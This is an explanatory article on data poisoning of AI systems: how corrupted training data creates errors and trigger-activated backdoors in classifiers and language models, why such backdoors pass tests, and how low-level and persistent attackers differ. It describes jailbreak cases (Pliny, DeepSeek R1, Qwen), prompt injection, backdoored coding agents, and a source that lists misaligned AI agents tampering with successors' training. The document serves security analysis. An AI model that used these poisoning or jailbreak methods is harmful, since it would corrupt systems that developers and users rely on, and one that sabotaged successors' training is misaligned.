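# Who would poison AI systems, and why: low-level attackers and persistent attackers

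## How AI systems are poisoned and what the attack can change

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from in order to change how the system later behaves. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from examples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated detection rules for computer worms.

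A small system shows why corrupted data has this power. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. Its developers collect pictures of aircraft and attach a label to each, such as "fighter jet" or "passenger jet". A training algorithm runs the pictures through the model, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that the mismatch shrinks. In symbols, the algorithm searches for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

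$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for that picture, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. Nothing in the formula refers to real aircraft. The labels are the only standard of correctness that the algorithm has.

In *Poison in the Well*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2021) imagines a data collector who renames a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet". The training algorithm treats the altered pair of picture and label like any other, and reduces the penalty on it by moving the model towards the wrong answer. One such picture among thousands usually has little effect, but enough of them, all wrong in the same way, will teach the classifier to label this kind of fighter as a passenger jet.

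### Where the examples come from

Few developers collect all their own training images. Many start from ImageNet, a public collection that held more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures in over 20,000 categories when Lohn wrote, and add only what their application needs. Others download an already trained model and retrain it slightly for a new task. Reusing datasets and models saves a great deal of money, but it also means that a corrupted one can affect every product built from it.

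Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn in several stages. During pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the correct answer, so whoever wrote the text in effect also wrote the labels. There is far more text than people can read. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens.

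Post-training, which shapes how the finished assistant behaves, uses much less data. Developers first train the model on good answers that people have written. Then people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the main model until its answers score well. Attackers can add false examples to any of these datasets, though some are much easier to reach than others.

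Public text is the most exposed to poisoning because developers scrape web pages, forums, Wikipedia and public code repositories, and strangers can write in all of these. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) points out that developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a false passage can survive in a snapshot long after editors have removed it from the site. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, as NIST notes, and the content at an address may change after someone has compiled the list.

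Text planted on the open web may never be used to train a model. *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced AI systems, describes this kind of poisoning as "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters, enters the training set or has the intended effect (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026). However, a small amount of text can be enough if it gets through. In one set of experiments cited in the report, 250 documents were sufficient.

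Attackers can also poison a system through paid labellers. Many developers send pictures or answers to large pools of online workers and combine their judgements, assuming that most of the workers are honest and careful. Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such work, in which 25 to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. This figure does not measure poisoning, because it comes from general survey work on the platform and most of the bad responses may be careless. But it suggests that a developer could have trouble telling a few malicious labels from ordinary bad ones.

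Private post-training data is harder to reach, and Banerjee and Aarne argue that changing it generally requires access inside the developer. They also judge, without having measured it, that developers probably vet this data less strictly than text from the web. However, if a developer trains on the "thumbs up" ratings that users give to answers, people outside the company contribute to post-training every day. Developers also import post-training data and partly finished models from elsewhere. In *Trained to betray*, the Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) name poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as ways to compromise coding assistants.

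Between collection and training, developers clean the data by removing duplicates, discarding oddities and converting everything to a common format. This often helps, but Hershkovitz warns that the same steps can remove the irregularities that would have revealed a tampered example.

### Three things that poisoned data can do

The fighter jet can go wrong in three quite different ways, depending on which labels change.

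If someone scrambles labels across the whole collection, so that fighters become airliners, airliners become helicopters and helicopters become gliders, the classifier becomes less accurate on every kind of aircraft. With relabelling this crude, the attacker may have to corrupt a large share of the examples. NIST describes a well-known 2008 demonstration on spam filters, in which researchers supplied training examples of spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to throw away legitimate mail.

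Alternatively, the attacker might change the labels only on pictures of one type of fighter. The classifier then still recognises helicopters, gliders and every other fighter, but makes the one error the attacker chose. NIST calls this targeted poisoning. Lohn concedes that in the simplest form of this attack, anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong. But in an experiment known as "poison frogs", researchers made a model mistake planes for frogs by making barely visible changes to pictures of frogs. They left every label correct, so checking the labels against the pictures would not have revealed the attack.

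A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. For example, an aircraft classifier might label fighters correctly unless they have a small emblem on the tail, in which case it labels them passenger jets. NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first such attack, in 2017, which used a small patch in the corner of a picture as the trigger. Later experimenters used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In a language model, the trigger can be a specific phrase or a broader context. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding model that introduces subtle security flaws when the context suggests that it is working on US government software.

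A backdoor requires more of the attacker than the other two attacks, because the attacker must both corrupt the training data and make sure the trigger later appears in the input. But it gives the attacker some control over when the system fails, whereas a scrambled classifier fails immediately and where everyone can see it.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks into sabotage and subversion, according to what they do for the attacker. Sabotage degrades a model's capabilities or performance by making it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or wasteful of computing power. Subversion embeds malicious behaviour so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. They count a consistent political slant, backdoors, and secret loyalties as subversion. A model with a secret loyalty covertly works for a particular person or group without needing a trigger.

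The scrambled classifier is clearly sabotage, and the emblem on the tail is clearly subversion. Banerjee and Aarne's scheme has no separate category for the single chosen error, but it fits better under subversion because the classifier still works except where the attacker benefits from a mistake. The distinction between sabotage and subversion also doesn't depend on whether something breaks. Banerjee and Aarne count a drone that refuses to engage any target bearing a certain mark as backdoored, although to its operator the drone has simply malfunctioned.

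Information security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted), and availability (the system works when people need it). Poisoning is primarily an attack on integrity. The attacker does not have to read anything secret or take anything offline. A poisoned classifier still answers promptly, but people can no longer rely on its answers.

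Sources disagree about whether the scrambled classifier is an attack on availability or integrity. NIST files general loss of accuracy under availability, on the ground that nobody can use a sufficiently bad model. Banerjee and Aarne treat it as an integrity attack, and *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists malfunction caused by poisoned data under integrity. Integrity seems the more useful category for a defender because it refers to the tampering rather than its consequence, and a record of where each example came from and who altered it helps against all three versions of the attack.

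### Attacks that resemble poisoning

Several other attacks can make a system call a fighter jet a passenger jet, and the remedies differ.

In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the input to a finished model. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe the standard example, in which a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon because of a disturbance too faint for a person to notice. Evasion and backdoors can look identical from the outside. NIST describes researchers who fooled a face recognition system with printed eyeglass frames, which exploited a weakness the model already had. Lohn describes others who created such a weakness by using poisoned training data to make a particular pair of glasses a trigger.

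Prompt injection works only on systems that take instructions in ordinary language. Such a system receives its instructions and the documents it reads through the same channel, so text in a document can act as a command. For example, an assistant that summarises reports on aircraft might read one containing the sentence "describe this plane as civilian" and do so. The injection is direct if the attacker types the command into the system, and indirect if the command is in a web page or file that the system reads for someone else. Neither kind changes the model's parameters.

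False documents cause a related problem through retrieval, which means looking up documents at the moment of answering. Here the document contains no command, only a false statement that this type of fighter is an airliner, and the assistant repeats it. People often call this poisoning too, but the remedy is different. The operator can correct the next answer by deleting the retrieved document and any copies. Deleting the source doesn't help if the model learned the falsehood in training, because the effect is now in the parameters. Hershkovitz notes that contaminated retrieval can become poisoned training data when a developer later trains on the documents that its system retrieved.

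Finally, in a model swap, the attacker trains a different model separately and substitutes it for the developer's. The developer's own training data may be clean, so an audit of it would find nothing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, digital fingerprints that no longer match if someone has replaced the file. Checksums don't help against poisoned data, because the poisoned model is the one the developer trained and its fingerprint will match.

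### Why a poisoned model can pass its tests

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on pictures they kept out of training. This test works well for detecting the scrambled labels. NIST says ordinary performance measures usually reveal a general loss of accuracy, and Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect.

Measuring overall accuracy is a poor way to detect the single chosen error. Suppose the test contains 10,000 pictures, 20 of which show the type of fighter the attacker cares about, and a clean model gets 95% of the 10,000 right, including those 20. If the poisoned model gets all 20 wrong and nothing else changes, its accuracy falls to 94.8%. The sampling error of a test that size is about 0.2 percentage points, so the developer would have no particular reason to look further. The backdoor may not lower accuracy at all, because none of the test pictures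 shows an aircraft with the emblem on its tail, so a larger test of the same kind would not help.

Recent work on language models shows the same pattern. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Anthropic trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with a backdoor hidden in 0.1% of the pre-training text. They then post-trained the models on clean data and turned them into agents that issue commands to a computer. The backdoor activated on 0.0% of ordinary requests. When the trigger was present, the largest model produced the attacker's command in 92.7% of tests.

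The second figure, 92.7%, is the share of tests in which at least one of 32 responses contained the command. The rate for a single response could be anywhere from about 3%, if only one response contained it in each successful test, to 92.7%, if all 32 did. The clean post-training had not removed the backdoor, and even a 3% rate would matter for an agent that handles the same files many times a day.

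## What separates a low-level attacker from a persistent one

A low-level attacker is a person or small group with little money and no inside access, who doesn't run a long campaign and uses openings available to anyone. An example is someone who adds wrong captions to a public collection of aircraft pictures and doesn't much mind which classifier learns from them. A persistent attacker is organised, pursues one chosen target for months or years, and has the resources to prepare, break into systems and continue after failures. An intelligence service would probably have to work this way to make one particular air force's classifier mistake one type of fighter for an airliner.

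These definitions combine the attacker's resources and skill, their access to the target, their patience, and how specific their goal is. An attacker who is high on one of these is often high on the others, but the attackers who are hard to classify are mostly high on one and low on another.

### Resources and skill

The most detailed published scale of attackers' resources comes from the American research organisation RAND. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), on how to stop thieves from copying a finished model's parameters, sorts hacking operations into five levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions in full.

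| Level | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget (US dollars) | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to 1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to 10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to 1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
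| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to 10 million | Vast infrastructure, help from a state |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to 1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades |

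Low-level attackers correspond roughly to levels 1 and 2, and persistent attackers to levels 4 and 5. Level 3 is in between.

RAND assigns a level to each operation, so the same people can appear at several levels. An experienced hacker who attacks targets at random belongs in level 1 with the hobbyists, and a capable group that makes a half-hearted attempt on a minor target belongs in level 2. The budgets also make states look more constrained than they are. RAND notes that a state reuses tools it has already paid for, so one more operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer.

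These figures date from 2024, and skilled attacks may be getting cheaper. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to let many moderately skilled attackers pose threats that used to require a state's resources.

### Access

RAND combines funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access into a single scale, with attackers at each level able to do everything those at lower levels can. The scale is convenient but works badly for poisoning, because someone with the right access may need little else.

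*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies attackers of AI agents by position, which determines their access, and separately by knowledge, goal and persistence. An external attacker can only put content where the agent may come across it. A malicious user has legitimate but limited access, and a supply-chain attacker can compromise the models or tools used to build the agent. For poisoned training data, the corresponding positions are the public web, the developer's labellers and users, and the developer's own storage.

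An attacker's position also affects what they know, because someone inside the company can check whether planted text reached the training set. Employees have this position through their jobs, and outsiders with enough money can buy it. Banerjee and Aarne list network intrusion, recruitment of employees, supply-chain compromise and social engineering (tricking staff) among the routes open to states.

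### Patience

Computer security specialists call patient attackers advanced persistent threats, or APTs. Security writers usually trace the term to US Air Force analysts, who began using it around 2006 to discuss certain intrusions with people outside government without disclosing whom they suspected. People now use it mostly for state-backed hacking groups.

In the term "advanced persistent threat", "advanced" refers to the attackers' skill and "persistent" to their commitment to a target. A skilled attacker may leave a well-defended target for an easier one, but a persistent attacker wants something that particular target has and will try again later.

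The difference matters because repeated attempts add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a single attempt will probably fail, but at least one of twelve will succeed about 72% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a failure makes the next attempt harder if the defender notices it and easier if the attacker understands it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists other advantages of time: a patient attacker can wait for favourable conditions, scout the target, and recover and learn from failed attempts. These advantages are especially valuable in poisoning because an outsider may have to wait months for the next model to come out before finding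 out whether anything worked.

Estimates of how long intruders stay hidden differ widely. RAND states that most APTs persist for years before anyone discovers them. Zhang cites figures for 2025 from the security company Mandiant, in which the median intruder had been inside for only 14 days at detection, and only about 12% had been there for more than six months. Both can be true, because the Mandiant figures aren't limited to state-backed groups. A ransomware gang, for instance, reveals itself when it demands payment. The Mandiant figures also measure time from the break-in, as Zhang notes, so they leave out the preparation. Neither estimate can include intrusions that nobody has found.

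### How specific the goal is

Some attackers would be happy to make any AI model worse, while others want a particular model to do one thing under one condition. In one version of Banerjee and Aarne's backdoored coding model scenario, the attackers are Chinese intelligence officers who want flaws only in American software. Attackers with a goal this specific can't switch to an easier victim, which is the main reason they tend to be patient.

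An attacker with a vague goal can also tolerate more failure. If a protester plants a hundred false documents and a developer's filters remove ninety, the remaining ten may still do some harm somewhere, which was all the protester wanted. The officers in the scenario gain nothing from a coding agent that is slightly worse at everything, and might lose their chance if the developer noticed and investigated.

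This scale measures how narrow the attacker's goal is, not how much harm it would do. A propagandist may want to influence millions of people and care little which model carries the message, while a fraudster may want one bank's system to overlook one account.

### How published lists divide attackers

Most published lists sort attackers by who they are. The two lists most relevant to poisoning, one by Banerjee and Aarne and the other by Hershkovitz, overlap less than you might expect. The lists that sort attackers by capability were made for other purposes.

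| Source | Purpose | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Aarne | Advise the US government on protecting the most advanced models from tampering | Nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents, terrorist organisations |
| Hershkovitz | Explain poisoning of any learning system to security officials and engineers | Nation-states, state-aligned proxies, insiders, corporate competitors, cybercriminals, supply-chain actors, hacktivists, low-resource actors |
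| RAND | Match defences against the theft of models to the attacker's capability | Five levels of operation |
| Zhang | Specify which attackers a developer has in mind when testing whether people could misuse a model | Six attributes: technical sophistication, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money, time |

RAND leaves training data poisoning out of its list of attack methods because a thief is less likely to need it. RAND's levels still help describe how much effort an attacker can make, but its experts did not rate how feasible poisoning is at each level.

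The US Department of Homeland Security has also published a study, *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Threats*. The study explores future threats of this kind so that the department can base its approach on risk, according to *Partner AI Publications*, a list from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Hershkovitz draws on the study for the entries on states and insiders.

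Banerjee and Aarne list four categories of attacker and Hershkovitz lists eight, partly because their scopes differ. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with national security and the most advanced models, so they have less reason to include a company that corrupts a rival's product. They also leave out criminals, arguing that other crimes pay better, while Hershkovitz includes them. Scope doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because Banerjee and Aarne's leading real-world example is Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who acted alone and fits none of their four categories. Hershkovitz has a category for "low-resource actors", which covers hobbyists, small activist cells and individuals.

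Hershkovitz has no separate entry for terrorists, but Banerjee and Aarne have one. They expect terrorists to have limited budgets and to rely on crude poisoning of public datasets, which would put them near the low-level end. RAND places "well-resourced terrorist organizations" at level 3, alongside professional criminal groups. Both judgements can be right if few terrorist groups are well resourced, but the label "terrorist" is then a poor guide to an attacker's capability.

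The lists also differ on what counts as an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne include AI systems that have developed their own goals and might tamper with the training of their successors, although they judged that models at the time probably could not do this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists automated attackers, but gives their motive as "whatever the operator's is", so the attacker is the operator using the AI system as a tool. Hershkovitz's supply-chain actors include hosts who unknowingly spread a poisoned model. Because data poisoning is deliberate, these hosts are better seen as a route for attackers.

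Banerjee and Aarne also consider what attackers risk if they are caught, which the other lists mostly leave out. States risk diplomatic damage, sanctions and retaliation, insiders risk prosecution, and terrorists risk both prosecution and military attack. They consider states the most likely to attempt an attack on a model's integrity, and insiders and terrorists moderately likely. They base these estimates on their own judgement rather than a count of past attacks, but they are right to treat willingness separately from ability, because an insider who is able to corrupt a dataset may decide not to risk prison.

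### Cases that fall between the two

A lone expert may be as skilled as a professional but have little money. Zhang describes two imaginary attackers who would use AI to cause harm. One is a radicalised microbiologist who works alone, has less than $1,000, and has pursued a plan for several months. The other is a criminal group of five people who have between $50,000 and $1 million and want to finish within a week. Zhang points out that calling both "moderately capable" would hide the fact that the attacker with far less money is the more patient one.

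A lone expert who poisons public data can wait with little effort, because text on a public site can sit there until someone collects it, whereas an intruder has to keep their presence in someone else's network secret. But expertise in machine learning doesn't give the expert access to the developer's storage, so on the access scale they remain a low-level attacker, though probably a better one than most.

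States can use crude methods. The Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of more than 180 fake news sites, is run with state-level patience, but it publishes on the open web, as anyone could, and its content can reach many models at once. RAND's practice of rating operations is useful here because the method is low-level but the attacker is capable. A state can have good reasons to choose such a method. Banerjee and Aarne note that even states have a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws and may not want to waste them on lesser targets, and that states face diplomatic consequences if someone identifies them. For a defender, the important difference is that a state can try something harder if the crude method fails, whereas a hobbyist has probably run out of options.

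An insider needs almost no money and doesn't have to break in. RAND still puts insiders at level 3 with crime syndicates, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that robust defence against either requires a similar investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. This grouping is reasonable for planning a security budget but less helpful for understanding poisoning, because a syndicate has to get into the network before it can alter private training data, while some employees edit that data as part of their work.

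Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to cause conspicuous damage, from those recruited by a state, rival or criminal group to plant subtle and lasting flaws. Recruited insiders combine a trusted position with what Hershkovitz calls "APT-level patience", and are part of a persistent attacker's operation. An aggrieved employee who corrupts a dataset one afternoon is close to a low-level attacker, except for having excellent access. But an insider working alone can also be patient, since an employee can stay in the job.

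A protest group that includes AI company employees is harder to classify, because those employees may or may not use their positions. Poison Fountain, a campaign whose organisers reportedly include such employees, encourages website owners to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect training data. As long as the group works only through public websites, it is a well-informed low-level attacker. If a member altered a file in an employer's storage, the group would have carried out an insider attack, even though its grievance was the same, and the member would face much more serious legal consequences.

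### Motive and capability

An attacker's motive and capability vary independently, so protesters are not always weak and states are not always sophisticated. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies RAND's levels to ordinary cybercrime. The criminals range from an amateur with several days and 1,000 dollars to a syndicate of ten professionals with several months and a million dollars, though presumably they all want money. Conversely, RAND's third level contains criminal hackers, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, who require a similar level of defence but want quite different things.

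Motive and capability are independent in that neither determines the other, but some combinations are much more common than others. Few people would spend ten million dollars to show off, and a secret loyalty is of little use to someone who only wants to embarrass the developer.

RAND describes its levels as thresholds along a continuum, and "low-level" and "persistent" are likewise the ends of a range. Attackers can move along that range. An activist who takes a job at an AI developer gains inside access without becoming richer or more skilled. A state that hires a criminal group, as Hershkovitz says some do for deniability, may acquire access the group already has.

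## Why people with few resources poison AI systems

People with few resources have poisoned AI systems, or tried to, to amuse themselves, gain recognition, protect their own work, or protest against the technology. Some analysts expect terrorist groups to try it too. Others do it for money or propaganda, using methods that require just as few resources. The motive matters to a defender because it determines what would satisfy the attacker. A prankster wants a funny screenshot, while an artist may be content if the developer doesn't use the artwork.

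### Mischief

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn its manner of speaking from the people who talked to it. Within hours, users were feeding it racist and sexist remarks, and Tay began to post abuse and Holocaust denial. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day and apologised, saying that some users had coordinated an attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked.

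The attackers needed only Twitter accounts and some free time. Hershkovitz includes Tay among four representative cases of real-world poisoning, and Stuart Millar of the security company Rapid7 also calls it poisoning in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. However, some of the worst posts came from a feature that let users make Tay repeat whatever they typed, which involved no learning. Microsoft didn't explain in its apology how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it had only repeated.

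Tay was an attractive target for pranksters because they could see the results almost immediately. With most models today, they would have to wait for the next version, which probably discourages people who only want a laugh. The wait matters less to someone who would enjoy having predicted the result.

### Curiosity and reputation

Banerjee and Aarne's main real-world example is Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher with a devoted following on X and GitHub (a site where programmers publish code). Pliny gained this following mostly through jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model ignores its safety rules. The repository where Pliny publishes them covered more than 25 models by early 2025.

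In July 2024, Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions among AI practitioners, suggested that text planted in public data would take about six months to affect new models. In January 2025, users found that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped its restrictions after a short request that mentioned Pliny's work. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) concludes that R1 learned to do this from the repository during training, and presents the episode as a real-world case of data poisoning and confirmation of Romano's prediction.

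Their main evidence is that the request worked without a live internet connection. If R1 couldn't search the web, it couldn't have found the repository while it was answering. But they don't describe how they made sure R1 was offline, and the request included an instruction to do research, which is odd if the model couldn't look anything up.

Even if R1 had been properly disconnected from the web, its response wouldn't show that someone had poisoned its training data. R1 could have learned from ordinary news and social media posts that Pliny is famous for jailbreaks, and complied for that reason, without anyone planting anything. It might also have complied with the same request if an invented name had replaced Pliny's. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator don't report testing other names, a success rate, or any trace of the repository in DeepSeek's training data. DeepSeek has published R1's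 parameters, so anyone with enough computing power could run a copy without web access and compare its responses to requests that name Pliny and requests that name nobody in particular.

Search is a serious alternative explanation because of a similar case from about the same time. Pliny announced a jailbreak of Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and in this case said openly that it used the model's search tool to retrieve text Pliny had put online months before. The model produced obscene song lyrics. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks told The Stack that he would classify this as indirect prompt injection, but added that the same text could become data poisoning if a model were trained on it.

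Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", which is more than the published evidence supports. R1 plausibly learned something about Pliny in training, but it's less clear that it learned the jailbreak itself, or that Pliny published the repository to poison models rather than to share jailbreaks with other people. Both people who reported the case also stood to gain from the more dramatic interpretation. Pliny's reputation depends on feats like this, and Figueroa works for 0DIN, which sells AI security services.

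Attackers who want a reputation tell everyone what they did, which helps defenders. An attacker who wanted to use a backdoor in R1 would have kept it secret.

### Self-defence

Image generators learn from pictures scraped from the web, including work by living artists who never agreed to it. In 2023 a group at the University of Chicago offered these artists a tool called Nightshade. It changes a picture's pixels in ways people can barely see, so that a model trained on the picture learns a false association. The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023) gives the example of a generator that produces a cat when asked for a photo of a dog.

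Artists wanted developers to ask permission and pay. Ben Zhao, who leads the Chicago group, compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes the researchers' statement that their goal was "not to break models, but to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data". Developers will buy licences if cleaning up scraped pictures costs more than licensing good ones.

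This plan works only if a few artists can noticeably affect a model trained on billions of pictures. Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed to corrupt close to 20% of the training set, which no group of artists could manage. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) observes that the number of pictures that matters is much smaller, because only a few of the billions teach the model about any one subject. If a billion training pictures include 1,900 of a particular kind of animal and artists add 100 poisoned ones, the poisoned pictures are 0.00001% of the whole collection but 5% of the training pictures for that animal.

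Shan and colleagues corrupted a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, with fewer than 100 poisoned pictures. The damage also spread to related prompts, and attacking many prompts at once made the model worse at generating images in general. The researchers put the poisoned pictures into the training data themselves, so their results show what happens if a developer trains on such pictures without cleaning them. They don't show that any company's generator has been damaged.

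Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. *LightShed*, a paper presented at a security conference in 2025, reports more than 8.8 million downloads of Nightshade and its sister tool Glaze, which is meant to stop a model from imitating an artist's style. These figures don't measure how many people the tools actually protected. The paper describes a method for undoing such protections. In its tests, the method recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. It can also remove the changes, which makes the pictures usable for training again. The University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, says they publicised the method to let artists know that these tools have serious problems.

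The problem may be hard to fix with a better tool, because developers can download and study any protection that is free to every artist. *AI poisoning*, a Polish essay on these methods (Wilkowski, 2026), adds that the artist must choose one protection before publishing a picture, while someone who wants to copy it can try any number of countermeasures afterwards.

An artist who wanted to keep a picture out of training still succeeds if the company detects the poison and deletes the picture. *Data Leverage* (2020), a study of how the public can put pressure on technology companies, points out that deleting poisoned data turns the poisoning into a "data strike", in which people withhold their data. The artist is worse off if the company removes only the poison, because the company then keeps the picture and the deterrent is gone.

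Others have taken up the same idea. *Train in Vain* (2026) proposes poisoning programmers' code to deter companies from training on it, while keeping it usable for everyone else. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) defends poisoning text as a response to companies exploiting personal data, and calls this "a state of mind, not vigilantism". Monash University and the Australian Federal Police built Silverer, a tool that lets people alter their own photographs to make them harder to turn into deepfakes.

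### Protest

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, has a much more aggressive aim. Its website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and then says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Nightshade's makers would presumably be happy if developers paid for the pictures they use, but Poison Fountain probably wouldn't accept anything from an AI company short of shutting down.

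Poison Fountain asks website owners to serve AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) text and computer code that looks normal but contains errors. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the claim that its members work for major US AI companies to an anonymous source of *The Register*, a technology news site. The same source argued that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world, so "what's left is weapons".

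Nobody has publicly confirmed who belongs to the group behind Poison Fountain or how many members it has. The best evidence about its size comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. In the Poison Fountain community, the service's developer wrote 53.6% of the posts with an identifiable author. This looks more like one very active person with an audience than a group of engineers, although the figures would miss any colleagues who never post on Reddit.

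Zhang and colleagues also checked 322 documents from the service by hand and found at least one real defect in 219 of them (68%), most often broken logic. They then ran the service's output through developers' published filters for cleaning training data. About 94% of the code passed, close to the 95% rate for genuine code, because the filters check the form of code, not whether it is correct. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the ordinary text passed, depending on the filter.

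Very little of this material seems to have reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training datasets draw on. It stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain between January and June 2026. That is far fewer than the 250 that sufficed in the experiments mentioned earlier, and those 250 all taught the model the same trick, whereas Poison Fountain's errors are all different. AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect, so they could have collected many more of these documents. The figure for code needs further caution because the filter is for code from public repositories, and Poison Fountain mostly serves web pages.

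Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on Poison Fountain's material, so no one has yet measured its effect on any model. They did find one page from a different tool, Nepenthes, in FineWeb, a released training dataset. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. One page of nonsense is unlikely to matter among the more than 443 million documents in the two portions of FineWeb that they searched, but it shows that text from a protester's website can get into a training set.

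Protesters have had more visible success with false stories. Members of a Reddit group for poisoning AI spread the joke that US Vice President J.D. Vance had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in June 2026, AI-written results on the search engine DuckDuckGo included the claim that Vance had infected President Trump and that both were dead. Dellinger attributes the error partly to the activists and partly to the AI system's tendency to invent connections. Because the claim appeared in search results, the system most likely retrieved the false story from the web, which would not require any model to have been trained on it. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026).

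Not all of these people are vandals, and most opponents of AI do not seem to be poisoners. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 Reddit posts that involved some concrete action against AI, and only 151 of them (4.6%) involved data poisoning, although this count leaves out most posts about Nightshade, which they classed with other tools for protecting images. They also found that people who posted about such actions were somewhat less likely to post abuse than other members of the same community who posted about as often. The rabies story may have been as much mischief as protest, but the people who discuss tools seem mostly interested in the tools.

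### Political violence

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a terrorist group might try to poison an AI system, either to slant a popular model in favour of its cause or to plant a backdoor in American military drones so that they fail in combat. They give no example of a group that has tried either.

Terrorist groups have small budgets and at most moderate technical skill, so Banerjee and Aarne expect only crude poisoning of public data from them. Banerjee and Aarne rate terrorists as less likely than states to succeed because they consider such attacks relatively easy to detect and mitigate.

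Public text is at least the right place to start for a group that wants to influence a chatbot, although a consistent political slant is easy to find by asking the model about politics. A drone's vision system probably learns mostly from military images that the public can't edit, so a group restricted to public data would have no obvious way to poison it. A group with a sympathiser inside a defence contractor would no longer have that restriction. Poisoning also seems a poor substitute for an ordinary attack if the group wants attention, since the results come slowly and look like a software fault.

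### The civil disobedience argument

Three academics at Monash University defend some poisoning as a modern form of civil disobedience in Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026). They compare it with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat on a segregated bus, and with workers who sabotaged their employers' business during labour disputes. They don't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

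1. AI companies commit a serious wrong when they scrape people's work and data without consent.
2. Other remedies have failed.
3. The harm from poisoning falls on the companies.
4. That harm is proportionate to the wrong.

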